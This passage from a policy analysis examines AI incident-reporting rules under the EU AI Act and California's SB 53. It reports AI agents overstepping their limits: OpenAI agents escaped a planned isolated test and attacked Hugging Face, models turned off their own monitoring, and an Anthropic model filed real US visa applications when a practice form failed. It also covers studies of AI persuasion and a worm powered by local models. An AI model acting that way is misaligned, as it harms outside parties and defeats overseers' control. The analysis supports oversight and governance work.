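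OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face, but Fischer and Presta report that the office found the disclosure insufficient and began investigating. By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). These inquiries were still preliminary in early December.

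### Testing before release

The same article reports that some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't apply to these tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development done on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models that customers couldn't use, so on this argument the company didn't have to report the incident to the AI Office, however serious it was.

The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked a real company over the internet. But OpenAI had planned a test in an isolated environment, and a court might classify the test by that plan instead of by where the agents ended up.

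The better reply is that the experimental versions may count as part of a model OpenAI already sold in Europe. The Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of a single life cycle that starts with the main pre-training run, so the duties for the earlier model could extend to versions built from it. If the versions came from a new pre-training run, the exemption is a much stronger defence. OpenAI hasn't published enough about them to show how they were built.

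SB 53 has no such exemption. Its duties extend to risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. An incident report must also state whether the incident was connected with internal use.

California's law clearly covers unreleased models but requires incident reports only in extreme cases. The EU's list includes much smaller harms but may not apply until a model is released. A developer may therefore not have to report a hack by an unreleased model under either law if nobody is injured.

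California could learn things from the regular summaries of internal-use assessments that it wouldn't learn from incident reports. If OpenAI assessed the risk of agents escaping from tests, it had to send the state a summary of that assessment. But the summary need not mention a recent escape, and the public can't see it. Legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

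### Which harms belong on the list

Calls for a longer list usually concern harms that build up gradually or don't involve death or property. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves. Suppose a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations. SB 53's catastrophic-harm category would exclude these deaths because they aren't a single incident, and probably also because encouraging suicide isn't among the listed kinds of conduct. Under the EU's definition, each death could be a serious incident on its own.

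The EU approach also has trouble with harm that accumulates. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents for assuming one AI system, one event and a simple chain of cause and effect. It argues that some of the most serious risks come from many small events adding up as systems interact. If a thousand trading agents each made a slightly bad decision because of the others, a provider that checked each decision separately might find nothing to report.

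Others would add automated AI research. The Carnegie report on SB 53 that Ziosi and colleagues published in November names recursive self-improvement as something California will have to address. Automated research doesn't fit easily in a list of harms because it is an activity that hurts nobody when it starts. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell anyone that AI systems have taken over most of its research. A law could require developers to disclose such a change, though it would have to define where ordinary help with programming ends.

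The main argument for a short list of harms is that it is easier to enforce. An official can check whether 50 people died much more easily than whether a chatbot undermined democracy. DLA Piper notes that the EU's definition contains many vague or undefined terms, and that companies have complained that this confuses them when they set up reporting systems. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the need to define harms and acceptable risks first among ten gaps in the country's AI rules. That supports defining harms clearly, whether the list is short or long.

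Defenders can also point to the separate state laws on companion chatbots, privacy, deepfakes and fraud that the Governor of California lists. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services similarly told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Adding a harm to an assessment duty obliges every covered developer to test for it, even if it never happens, while adding it to a reporting duty requires little work until something goes wrong. Automated research and loss of control are fairly easy to report because the developer can notice them. Manipulation is better suited to an assessment because a developer may never see a distinct event in which many people changed their minds.

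### Persuasion as a test of the longer list

The EU code's list includes harmful manipulation, but the states' lists do not. SB 53 comes closest, because it lists theft by false pretences among the crimes an unsupervised model might commit. It could therefore cover a model that talked people out of their savings, if the losses from one incident were large enough, but not one that persuaded them of a political opinion.

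The evidence that AI can persuade is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result matters more than an ordinary opinion survey because people gave money. The findings also suggest that AI is more persuasive than the skilled staff a campaign could hire, and a chatbot can hold far more conversations than they can.

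By contrast, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

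Together these results support assessing manipulation, but they change which scenarios deserve attention. A model that persuades people even when they know it is trying to, perhaps on behalf of a campaign or a fraudster, is a more likely danger than the familiar fear of a chatbot that slowly and secretly shifts its users' politics, which worked badly here.

A small effect could still matter across many users. If a chatbot with 10 million users in a country changed the minds of 1% of them, that would be 100,000 people, enough to decide a close election. But changing someone's opinion on one economic policy may not change their vote, and rival chatbots might push users in opposite directions. The experiment tested only one topic and one method, so it doesn't rule out more effective covert techniques.

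This evidence makes it harder for the states to leave out manipulation as speculative, but it doesn't solve the problem of measurement. A legislature would still have to decide how much persuasion is harmful, and an advertising agency, a public health campaign and a foreign intelligence service might all use a model with the same persuasion score. The EU's code leaves much of that decision to the provider.

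### Lowering the bar for reports

Most current proposals would keep the list of harms roughly as it is and require reports of less serious events. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, Governor Newsom asked state agencies to advise by November 16 on widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The wider definition was to cover the incidents that large developers had recently disclosed, so Newsom was in effect admitting that the existing one had missed them.

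Two days after that deadline, Newsom's office announced recommendations that call for expanded incident reporting, but the definition stays the same until the Legislature amends SB 53.

On the same day as Newsom's order, the research organisation GovAI set out a more detailed plan in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The plan would require reports of *near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. It would explicitly cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and require independent investigations of the more serious ones. Developers would have to preserve specified data, fix the failures that investigators found and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

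The demand for independent investigation responds to a weakness in the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine what its agents had done, but only over the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded, so the public learned much less about the company than about its agents.

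Even trivial near misses can be useful. In one test, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model went to the real State Department website and submitted the form there. It filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Officials processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. The incident did almost no harm, but other developers would want to know that an agent may go to the real site when a test page breaks.

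Too many such reports could bury the important ones. OpenAI's 80 losses of control would be manageable, since they would come to about three a week even if they had all happened within six months. But the private plaintiffs refer to reports that companies across the industry were investigating thousands of events. A small state office could hardly read thousands of accounts of misdirected web forms carefully.

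A law could require more reporting than SB 53 does, without requiring developers to report everything, by naming a few events that a developer can recognise without estimating the risk of catastrophe. Two examples are a model entering an outside computer system without permission and a model turning off its own monitoring. Those two events would have covered all three of OpenAI's cases. The 2026 incidents mostly fell outside the harm definitions because of how severe the harm had to be, while much of the argument over enforceability is about how many harms a law should name.

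Companies may resist candid reporting if each report can be used as evidence against them. GovAI suggests piloting a *safe harbour*, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and honestly. The Commission already states that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, however, California's attorney general cites the company's admission of more than 80 incidents. If a safe harbour were too generous, a careless developer could escape liability by filing its reports on time.

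In October the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it appointed an official to design the process, Hoefer reports. This statement is broader than SB 53, but no statute backs it. The day after the appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents.

All these plans mainly target the companies that build the leading models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for independent reporting on smaller models and on the agents people build from them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that AI models anyone can run locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, there might be no frontier developer to file a report, and the first account would probably come from the victims.
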